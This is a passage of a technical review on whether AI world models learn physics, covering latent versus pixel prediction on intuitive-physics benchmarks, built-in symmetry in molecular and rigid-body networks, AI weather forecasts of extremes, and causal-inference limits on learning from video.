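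In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose sharply from near 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise at a similar depth, so training on pixels also produced features that separate possible events from impossible ones. Smaller versions of VideoMAEv2 did not reliably show the rise. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' size, data or objective could be responsible. If the cause was size, then latent prediction produces these features in smaller models than pixel prediction does.

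Neither encoder seemed to work like a physics engine, which would use one compact list of positions and velocities for every task. Probes could read a ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. The features that encoded direction had almost nothing in common with those that separated possible from impossible events. The physical information was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output, so a test that uses only an encoder's final features may miss some of it.

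### Two harder tests

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the surprise test harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way. In the two possible videos, the ball changes course when the brick is there and carries straight on when it isn't. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes, so a model can't succeed by treating one outcome as more normal. The scenes test the principles that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and remain solid.

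The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both versions. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned features | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned features | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos, 4B | Compressed codes | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 |

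On the original test, Cosmos, a video generator, did almost as well as V-JEPA 2. This is strong evidence that models can pass such tests without latent prediction. On IntPhys 2, every model was close to chance, even though Bordes and colleagues usually tried about a dozen settings and reported the best. V-JEPA 2 came first, but by only a few points on about 500 pairs.

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer et al.) applies a similar idea to question answering. It asks the same question about two nearly identical videos with opposite answers, and a model has to get both right. A model that ignores the video and always gives the same answer scores zero. People scored 92.9%, the best open video-language model at the time scored 40.2%, and random guessing would score 25%.

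### Robustness, the arrow of time and planning

Three comparisons from 2026 reached different conclusions about the two objectives. The one most favourable to latent prediction, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., May 2026), compared four frozen encoders of about 300 million parameters each: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism, which Google trained partly by matching videos to text.

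The V-JEPA encoders lost less accuracy on damaged video. On a set of kitchen videos with added noise, blur and other distortions, V-JEPA 2.1 kept 87% of its accuracy on average, compared with 81% for VideoMAEv2. The gap was much larger when random blocks of the video were blanked out. At the most severe level, V-JEPA 2.1 was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 8.8% for VideoMAEv2.

The team also played videos backwards, which should turn "opening the fridge" into "closing the fridge". Their score multiplied the share of changed answers that switched to the opposite action by a measure of how much the features had changed. On the kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.77 × 0.63 = 0.49 and VideoMAEv2 scored 0.61 × 0.44 = 0.27. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the difference to V-JEPA learning to predict future patches from earlier ones. That can't explain why the original V-JEPA also scored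 well, because its training hides the same areas throughout the clip and, as Garrido and colleagues note, it is never trained to predict the future.

To test planning, the team attached the same small action-conditioned predictor to each encoder and had a simulated robot arm open drawers and close doors. On clean video, the arm succeeded in nearly every attempt with either V-JEPA encoder and failed in most attempts with the other two. On damaged video, it succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and one with VideoMAEv2. These are the largest differences in any of the comparisons, and planning is what LeCun most wants from a world model.

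Alrasheed and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2 owed its results to its larger training set of 22 million clips, compared with about 2 million for the original V-JEPA. The extra data raised accuracy on the kitchen videos from 68.6% to 77.6% but barely changed sensitivity to the direction of time. Both models scored about 70% on Something-Something v2.

It is much less clear that the objective explains the gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2. The encoders differed in their training videos, resolution and clip length, and the team says its findings are consistent with an effect of the objective but don't prove one. On Something-Something v2, VideoMAEv2 scored 51.8%, about 18 points below the V-JEPA models. When Bardes and colleagues changed only the prediction target, the gap on the same dataset was 0.2 points. The two studies used somewhat different classifiers and training recipes, but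 most of the 18 points probably came from something other than the choice between pixels and features.

### Rankings that change with the probe

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, June 2026) found no consistent winner. The researchers froze six models and trained probes of different strengths to judge whether videos were physically possible. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features averaged over the clip. An attentive probe is a small transformer that can compare different moments and parts of the picture. The table shows the percentage of IntPhys 2 scenes and Minimal Video Pairs that each probe got right.

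| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, came last on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe and first with an attentive one. The same change of probe moved LTX-Video, a diffusion generator, from first to last on Minimal Video Pairs. A strong probe can compute things the encoder has not, while a weak one can miss information the encoder stores in a complicated form. Neither ranking is correct in general, because the appropriate probe depends on how much further processing a world model would apply to the features.

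VideoMAE's lead on IntPhys 2 is also uncertain. The test set had only 51 scenes, so the gap between 73.9% and 66.0% amounts to about four scenes. V-JEPA 2's scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs of the probe. Because of this variation, V-JEPA 2's higher score than V-JEPA 2.1 is also weak evidence that the older encoder represents physics better.

The 95.0% for V-JEPA is not comparable with the 40.2% that Krojer and colleagues reported for a video-language model. Punzo and colleagues kept only questions about physical plausibility and trained their probes on almost 3,000 similar pairs. All the questions they kept came from IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel, the three datasets on which Garrido and colleagues had tested V-JEPA without such training. The probes may have learned what a violation looks like in those datasets.

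Larger models were not consistently better in the June study. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders of the same size but trained on different data, most differences were not statistically significant, though V-JEPA did significantly better on Minimal Video Pairs.

### More physical detail or steadier rollouts

*Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, November 2026) removed that difference by training two identical small encoders on the same videos of a simulated walking figure. One learned to reconstruct the video, and the other learned by V-JEPA's method. A linear probe predicted 24 numbers describing the figure's height, posture and velocities with an average R² of 0.78 from the reconstructing encoder and 0.47 from the JEPA encoder. This result is consistent with the concern that latent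 prediction can discard physical information.

Rollouts gave the opposite ranking. For each encoder, Kosova and Croce trained a transformer to predict how the features would change after an action. They compared its error when it continued from its own predictions with its error when it received the correct features at every step. Averaged over 47-step rollouts, the first error was 8.0 times the second for the reconstructing encoder and 6.5 times for the JEPA encoder. The JEPA features also changed less when they added noise to the video.

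The ratio measures how fast errors grow relative to each model's own starting point, so the lower ratio doesn't show that JEPA rollouts predicted the figure's movements more accurately. Features that contain less of the physical state may be easier to predict. The training also differed in more than its targets, because the reconstructing encoder received the whole clip while the JEPA encoder had to fill in hidden areas. VideoMAE reconstructs hidden areas too, so it might have given a different result.

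Hiding 90% of the frame, as Bardes and colleagues had done, made JEPA training unstable, probably because the figure is small and little of it stayed visible. To prevent collapse, Kosova and Croce had to hide only about half the frame and vary the figure's position. Both encoders had about 5 million parameters and learned from a single environment, so larger models trained on varied video might behave differently.

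### Whether the error measures physical surprise

A latent predictor's error might be high because an event is impossible or merely hard to predict. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) separated these explanations using a rendered ball that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. They made 256 versions of the scene and measured V-JEPA 2's average error.

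| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. A ball that keeps falling may be easier to extrapolate. Hristov and colleagues used a single error threshold to label clips as impossible. This method was right only 53.9% of the time and wrongly flagged every clip in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

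Repeating one frame throughout a clip also usually gave a higher error than the original moving video, while shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error slightly. A linear probe was 97.7% accurate with V-JEPA 2 and 95.3% accurate with VideoMAEv2 at identifying which of four colour treatments a video had received, so latent prediction had not discarded colour. This is compatible with LeCun's argument, since an object's colour rarely changes and is therefore easy to predict, but it means the error reflects appearance as well as physics.

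Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, raised a similar doubt about the IntPhys result. Turning a video upside down or playing it backwards can make its physics impossible, but mirroring it left to right cannot. On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for upside-down and backward videos, as it should. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, its error rose for mirrored videos instead. They suggest that V-JEPA may be responding to unusual patterns of motion, such as an object suddenly jumping, rather than to impossible physics.

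These results also point to a limitation of the method of Yuan and colleagues, which uses V-JEPA 2's prediction error to choose the most plausible of several generated clips. The method improves benchmark scores, so the error is useful on average. But it might well choose a clip of a ball falling through a table over one of the ball landing on it.

Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes on IntPhys 2. The probes were right 57.9% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with VideoMAEv2. Punzo and colleagues had also used linear probes on these encoders, but found that VideoMAEv2 did better. The teams chose different layers, scenes and scoring rules, and these differences were evidently enough to reverse the result.

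### Objective, scale and network are separate choices

V-JEPA, VideoMAE and LTX-Video are all transformers. Bardes and colleagues switched from predicting pixels to predicting learned features without changing the encoder, as did Kosova and Croce. Evidence for predicting learned features is therefore not evidence against transformers. It isn't evidence against scale either, since the predictors in *RoboJEPA* were trained on learned features and improved predictably with compute.

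The planning results give some reason to prefer latent prediction for robots, but the case that video models need it to learn physics is weak. A better test would train models of several sizes with each objective on the same clips, then compare them on speeds and collisions missing from those clips. None of these studies did that, so it is unclear whether latent prediction only saves compute, which would correspond to a lower A in the scaling law, or can reach an accuracy that pixel prediction never would.

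## Building physical structure into the model

Designers can also build known physics into a network before training. Like latent prediction, this might only save compute. Molecules and rigid objects are good test cases because physicists know their symmetries exactly, so researchers can compare a network built to obey a symmetry with one that has to learn it.

### Forces that turn with the molecule

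Suppose one atom is at (0, 0, 0), another is at (1, 0, 0), and the first feels a pull of (2, 0, 0) towards the second. If we turn the molecule by 90 degrees, the second atom moves to (0, 1, 0) and the pull becomes (0, 2, 0). In general, if x stands for the atoms' positions, F(x) for the forces on them and R for any rotation, then

F(Rx) = R·F(x)

A network whose predictions always satisfy this rule is equivariant under rotation.

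One way to guarantee equivariance is to have the network compute a number from the distance between two atoms, then multiply it by the vector from one atom to the other. Rotating the atoms together doesn't change the distance, so the number stays the same, while the vector rotates and the predicted force rotates with it. This holds for any parameter values, even before training. The network still has to learn how the strength of the force depends on distance.

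An unconstrained network receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so learning the right force at (1, 0, 0) doesn't determine its prediction at (0, 1, 0). Engineers usually train such networks on randomly rotated copies of the data (data augmentation), but this makes their predictions only approximately symmetric. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that larger models, more data and better training improved symmetry in image models more than an architectural fix designed for the purpose. But the models were less symmetric on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for out-of-distribution images.

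A built-in symmetry also has to match the system being modelled. If we tip a table on its side, a ball still falls towards the ground, so a rotation-equivariant model of the scene needs the direction of gravity as one of its inputs.

### Conserved energy and hybrid simulators

Designers can make a network's forces conserve energy by having it predict only a molecule's potential energy e. The program then calculates each force as the downhill slope of that energy, f = −∂e/∂x. For example, if e = x², the force is −2x. An atom that travels round a loop back to its starting position also returns to its starting energy, so the forces can't add energy over the loop. A network that predicts forces directly doesn't guarantee this, but it takes less compute to train.

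Calculating forces from the energy doesn't require a specialised network. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer to predict forces directly, then fine-tuned it to calculate them from the energy. In short simulations of five molecules, the fine-tuned version conserved energy, while the energy drifted significantly with a version that predicted forces directly. However, the change made training less stable.

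A hybrid goes further and keeps a physical simulator inside the model. In its simplest form, each step is

s[t + Δt] = s[t] + Δt·(physics(s[t]) + network(s[t]))

The simulator computes the known part of the change, and the network predicts the rest. NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model of the atmosphere, solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as clouds. The equations still hold in unfamiliar conditions, but the network's predictions may not. The network that extrapolated so well on the ball videos is similar in that it has a built-in rule for updating positions and velocities.

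### Half the error at every budget

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared two unusually well-matched transformer designs. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other worked in much the same way but was equivariant under rotations, shifts and reflections. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The models received the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and had to predict the positions at the next. Both designs could move each object only as a rigid whole, so even the ordinary transformer had some physics built in.

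With training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the equivariant design had about half the error of the ordinary one. The fitted exponents were −0.236 for the equivariant design and −0.268 for the ordinary one, with overlapping confidence intervals. The equivariant design therefore showed a lower A but no better α. On the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer needs about 20 times as much compute to reach the same error at the low end of the range and about 9 times as much at the high end.

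Those figures count theoretical operations. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in actual training time, partly because their equivariant code used the chips less efficiently. This slowdown could cancel most of the advantage in practice.

The team also held compute fixed and varied the number of distinct examples. With little data, the equivariant transformer's lead widened substantially. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times. With plenty of data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead, so its advantage did not come only from needing fewer examples.

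### Different exponents for molecular forces

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, got a result much more favourable to built-in structure. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million examples from quantum-mechanical calculations. All four had locality built in, because they passed information only between nearby atoms. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent.

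| Network | Geometry it uses | Largest size | Exponent | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 79 million | −0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Distances, and arrows between atoms | 63 million | −0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 8.3 million | −0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Detailed patterns of direction around each atom | 3.7 million | −0.403 | 6 times |

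If these exponents hold at larger scales, the gap between the designs will keep growing. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of theoretical operations, so inefficient code did not change it. GemNet-OC's fitted curve is lower than eSEN's only at budgets below about 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not rely on models learning symmetry from data, especially as the models scale. Their table suggests a narrower conclusion. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotational symmetry, yet their exponents differ far more from one another than EGNN's does from the unconstrained network's. Most of the improvement seems to come from richer descriptions of angles and directions. Tests within eSEN support this, since its exponent improved when the team allowed finer directional detail and kept the symmetry the same. Symmetry still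 matters because it lets designers add that detail without making predictions depend on which way the molecule faces.

On this reading, the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Brehmer and colleagues changed little besides symmetry and found a constant advantage, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that also differed in depth and in the geometry they could represent.

Teaching the symmetry through the training objective didn't help. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added an error term for five rotated copies of each molecule, each example took six times as much compute and the exponent stayed the same. In a separate test, they trained the unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1% of the data. Augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the original exponent of about −0.14, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

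### A transformer with no built-in geometry

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer that received raw coordinates and had no built-in symmetry or locality, but it stopped improving almost immediately. Kreiman and colleagues successfully trained such a transformer, with a billion parameters, on a related dataset. They compared it with a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained on the same 4 million molecules with roughly the same compute.

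| | Transformer, 1 billion | eSEN, 6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Training speed (atoms per second) | 42,000 | 32,000 |
| Time for one prediction (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. It was also faster despite having over 150 times as many parameters, because chips and software suit the large, regular calculations in transformers.

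After training on rotated molecules, the transformer predicted forces that turned almost correctly with the molecule. The average cosine similarity between the predicted forces and the properly rotated ones was above 0.99, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to an error in direction of about 8 degrees. The transformer also learned a kind of locality. In its early layers, the attention weight between two atoms fell roughly as 1/r² with distance and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, close to the cutoffs that designers choose by hand. Kreiman and colleagues point out that electrical forces decay in a similar way, though this doesn't show that the network calculates such forces.

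In tests with artificial energies that varied as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, the learned weights fell off too slowly at first but came closer to the true rule as the data and model grew. This supports the strongest form of the scale view, because the physical structure emerged without being built in.

Differences in training probably explain why one plain transformer failed and the other succeeded. Kreiman and colleagues first trained their transformer to predict positions, forces and energies as tokens, as a language model predicts words, and then to output exact numbers. They also used large batches and restarted with a lower learning rate whenever training became unstable. As with the orbit networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, researchers could easily have mistaken the effects of a poor training recipe for a limit of the architecture.

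The near tie is harder to reconcile with the exponents. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the fitted laws of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh would give the unconstrained network about 27 times eSEN's error. However, this extrapolates to roughly 200 times the compute of their largest unconstrained run, and the two teams used different unconstrained designs. Kreiman and colleagues also made many training passes over a fixed set of molecules, which may have limited eSEN's accuracy. They compared the transformer with eSEN at only one amount of compute, so the comparison can't show which model's error falls faster. The transformer's error was still falling predictably at a billion parameters.

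### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is the largest real-world test of whether learned models need built-in physics. Conventional models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models are trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, and they now often outperform conventional ones.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of tropical cyclones in the 2025 season from Google DeepMind's FGN and the physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a simulator many times from slightly different starting points. FGN forecast location better for about 90% of 41 storms, but underestimated the strongest winds. They also note that in another benchmark, TCBench, a physical ensemble beat the learned ensembles on storm tracks.

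FGN also learned a physical relationship that its training objective didn't enforce. Cyclones with lower central pressure have stronger winds, but FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately. The rank correlation between central pressure and wind speed was still −0.83 in its forecasts, close to the −0.88 in the reference data, even though its storms were too weak.

None of this shows how a model handles a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained several copies of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One copy had all the data, one had no Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and others lacked such cyclones only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested every copy on Category 5 storms from 2018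 to 2023.

All the copies forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones anywhere could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Category 2 winds reach at most 177 km/h and Category 5 winds start at 252 km/h, so this copy had to extrapolate by at least 40%. Kang and colleagues' ball models failed a similar test, and in both cases the failure did not show up in the average score.

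The copies that lacked strong storms in only one ocean showed more promise in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. Hassanzadeh told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that AI models can forecast an event with no precedent in one region if it has occasionally happened in another. He said the team had reached the same conclusion about Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024. Whether a storm is out-of-distribution for such a model therefore depends on weather worldwide rather than on local history.

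### Record heat

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast and found that the physical forecast performed better on record-breaking events. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang said the models behave as if past extremes set an "implicit ceiling".

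Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue that much of this apparent ceiling comes from the training objective (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026). Physics World reported that Zhang's team had tested only deterministic models, which give a single answer. When such a model is trained on squared error, that answer is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the model predicts 39. If the local record is 40, it therefore doesn't forecast a record, even though there is a 50% chance of one. A single run of a physical simulator gives one possible outcome rather than the average, so it can show the record.

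Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the physical ensemble with two DeepMind models that also produce many possible outcomes, FGN and GenCast, on land temperatures in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day. Three days ahead, FGN's probabilities of a record were 24% more accurate than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's were 21% more accurate. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of records were hotter than every run in the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast.

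Part of the physical ensemble's problem was that its runs were too similar. A simple statistical correction cut the share of records the ensemble missed to 9–16%, though its probabilities remained less accurate than those of the learned models. The learned models' advantage on records also depended on the data used to check the forecasts. It was inconsistent with ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, but returned, at 7–19%, with measurements from weather stations.

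This largely rebuts the claim that AI models can't forecast records, but it doesn't answer the question Sun and colleagues asked. A temperature of 40 degrees breaks records in London but is ordinary in many other places, so a model could have learned about such heat from those places' data. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation beyond the training data.

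The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) listed hybrids among the remedies when it announced Zhang's study. Wessel and colleagues tested one hybrid, NeuralGCM, in an appendix. It beat the physical ensemble at most levels of heat, but on records the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence about hybrids because NeuralGCM doesn't forecast temperatures near the ground, so the team had to use air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, on a coarser grid and in a different year. Retraining NeuralGCM with strong cyclones removed from its training data would show more clearly whether its built-in equations help with unseen extremes.

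### The Bitter Lesson and the reply to it

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the general argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers put their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs. On this view, building in physics helps in the short term but distracts researchers from methods that scale.

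Several results in this section fit that pattern. Learned weather models beat simulators built on a century of physics, and a plain transformer nearly matched a specialised network on molecules. Brehmer and colleagues mention AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 protein model, whose designers found no benefit from equivariance and used data augmentation instead.

Defenders of built-in structure reply that symmetry and locality differ from chess heuristics, which apply only to certain positions in one game. Rotational symmetry applies to every molecule and remains correct as the data grow. Sutton's essay allows for this view. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use certain kinds of invariance and convolution, which applies the same local rule across an image. Many learned weather models likewise have a spherical or graph structure that reflects the shape of the Earth. Most also depend on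 physics indirectly, because they start from an estimate of the current weather produced partly by a physical model.

The claim that such structure takes little compute is less secure. It reduces the number of parameters and examples a network needs, but Brehmer's and Kreiman's teams both found that the specialised operations can run slowly. If symmetry gives only a constant advantage, a simpler design that uses the chips more efficiently could cancel it. But if richer geometry improves the scaling exponent, more compute favours the structured design, contrary to Sutton's argument. The molecular results suggest that it does improve the exponent, but the largest eSEN in that scaling study had fewer than 4 million parameters.

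This kind of structure is also much harder to build into a model that learns from video. The molecule and rigid-body networks received exact positions, and the weather models received grids of temperature, wind and pressure, but a video model receives only pixels. When a camera moves round a cup, a hidden handle may come into view, so no fixed formula can produce the new image from the old one. The model has to estimate where objects are in three dimensions, and its errors would carry over into any built-in physics.

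## Whether the missing ingredient is a different kind of data

Even a model that located every object correctly would lack facts that a camera doesn't record, such as mass and friction. A wooden block and a steel block with the same paint look alike until somebody pushes them. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulations around this problem. In one, a robot arm always follows the same path into a freestanding wall, but the wall may slide or topple depending on the floor's friction and the height of contact. They argue that more video may not help existing models with such cases, because different physical systems can produce the same footage but behave differently when a robot acts on them.

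### Two worlds with identical records

Passive observation means recording what happens, while intervention means changing something and recording the result. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a small example of how much this difference can matter. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and half recover whether or not they take it. One explanation is that the drug does nothing. Another is that there are four equally common kinds of patient:

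| Kind of patient | Chooses the drug | Recovers without it | Recovers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

D recovers and A doesn't among those who choose the drug, while C recovers and B doesn't among those who refuse it. The records therefore look as they would if the drug were useless, and adding a million more patients would not change that. But if a doctor gave everyone the drug, three-quarters would recover instead of half. The effect can be seen only by intervening, because the people the drug would help never take it.

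The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this example. It concerns three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls seeing (what happens), doing (what would happen if we did something) and imagining (what would have happened if we had acted differently). For any causal system, there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about doing. Experiments almost never settle every question about imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing power or more data of the same kind can close these gaps by itself.

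Assumptions can close these gaps, though, and the theorem makes almost none. Someone who knows which variables can influence which others can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Physics offers strong assumptions of this sort, such as that causes precede their effects and that the same laws hold everywhere. Ordinary video also contains many interventions, because it shows people pushing, dropping and pouring things, even if nobody records the forces. The theorem shows that when footage fits several explanations, the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias, and more footage of the same kind won't settle it. It doesn't show that a network can't learn physics from video.

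### What a competent agent must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind describe what an agent must know if it already performs well. One, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, and knows how conditions have changed since its training. If the agent chooses almost as well as possible after a wide range of changes to every variable in its environment, an observer could use its choices alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is perfect. The proof mixes different changes until the agent's decision flips, then calculates the underlying probabilities from the mixtures at which it flips.

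The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem assumes that a decision doesn't change the environment that determines its success, which fits a diagnosis better than a robot's movements. The theorem also allows rare exceptions, in which a variable happens to have no effect on the best decision.

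Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do act on their environment. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If p is the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, an observer can estimate p from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

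√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its preference which one it is more likely to achieve. Many such choices narrow down the probability. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201.

This theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. The goals must also involve more than one step, because an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

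Both theorems show that a competent agent must have learned a world model, but not how to train such an agent. They hold for any architecture and training method, so they give no reason to prefer LeCun's design to a larger transformer. Richens and colleagues see a case for designs with an explicit world model, since agents can't avoid learning one. But the same result is compatible with the possibility that a large network could form a model by itself if it trains on enough varied tasks. Richens and Everitt are more definite about data. They say an agent can't learn the causal model if the training data don't determine it, however strong the incentive.

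### When the recorded actions never vary

Recording actions isn't enough if the actions are always the same. Suppose a robot always pushes a block towards its target. A model can predict the next frame from the current one and ignore the action. If someone then gives the model an action that moves the arm away, it may still show the block approaching the target.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* by changing the data while keeping the architecture and training recipe fixed. In their main task, a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block into place. Their method, AIM, has the arm try actions that are easy to identify from their results and visit states that the existing data cover poorly.

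The table shows how well the models predicted the positions of the arm and the block over 33 steps. The scores measure recall, the share of an object's true pixels that the prediction covers. In one test, a weak robot attempts the usual task, and in the other, a robot pushes the block away from the target.

| Training episodes | Arm, usual task | Block, usual task | Arm, pushing away | Block, pushing away |
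|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 from AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |

On the usual task, a hundred times more expert data hardly improved predictions of the arm, while 500 well-chosen episodes improved them greatly. This is some of the clearest evidence that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. The evidence is less clear for the block, whose motion depends on contact as well as on the command. When the robot pushed the block away, the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes still predicted the block's position best.

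Unusual data didn't always help either. Adding 500 episodes of a robot recovering from mistakes raised the arm's score on the usual task only to 0.272, and adding 500 episodes from a standard curiosity method lowered it to 0.222. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such episodes may be too different from the expert data for a model to connect the two. All of the experiments were in simulation, so it is unknown whether 500 episodes would help a real robot as much.

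The benefit of variety fits two earlier results. In one, models improved more with more combinations of falling objects than with extra data of the original kind. In the other, random walks through New York's streets helped more than extra data of the original kind.

### Human video against robot recordings

If precise records of actions were mainly what was missing, robot data should be much better for training than videos of people. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HumanScale* with a model that predicts both future video and a robot's next actions. Starting from the video generator Wan 2.2, they trained one copy on 5,000 hours of robot recordings and another on 5,000 hours of first-person video of people, using software to estimate the people's actions from their hand positions. They then trained both copies further, in the same way, on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks.

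On new recordings of those 15 tasks, the error in predicted actions was similar after human video (0.0067) and robot data (0.0071). On 25 unfamiliar tasks, it was about 20% lower after human video (0.0204) than after robot data (0.0254). Increasing the human video from 100 to 5,000 hours steadily reduced the error on the unfamiliar tasks, while increasing the robot data made no consistent difference.

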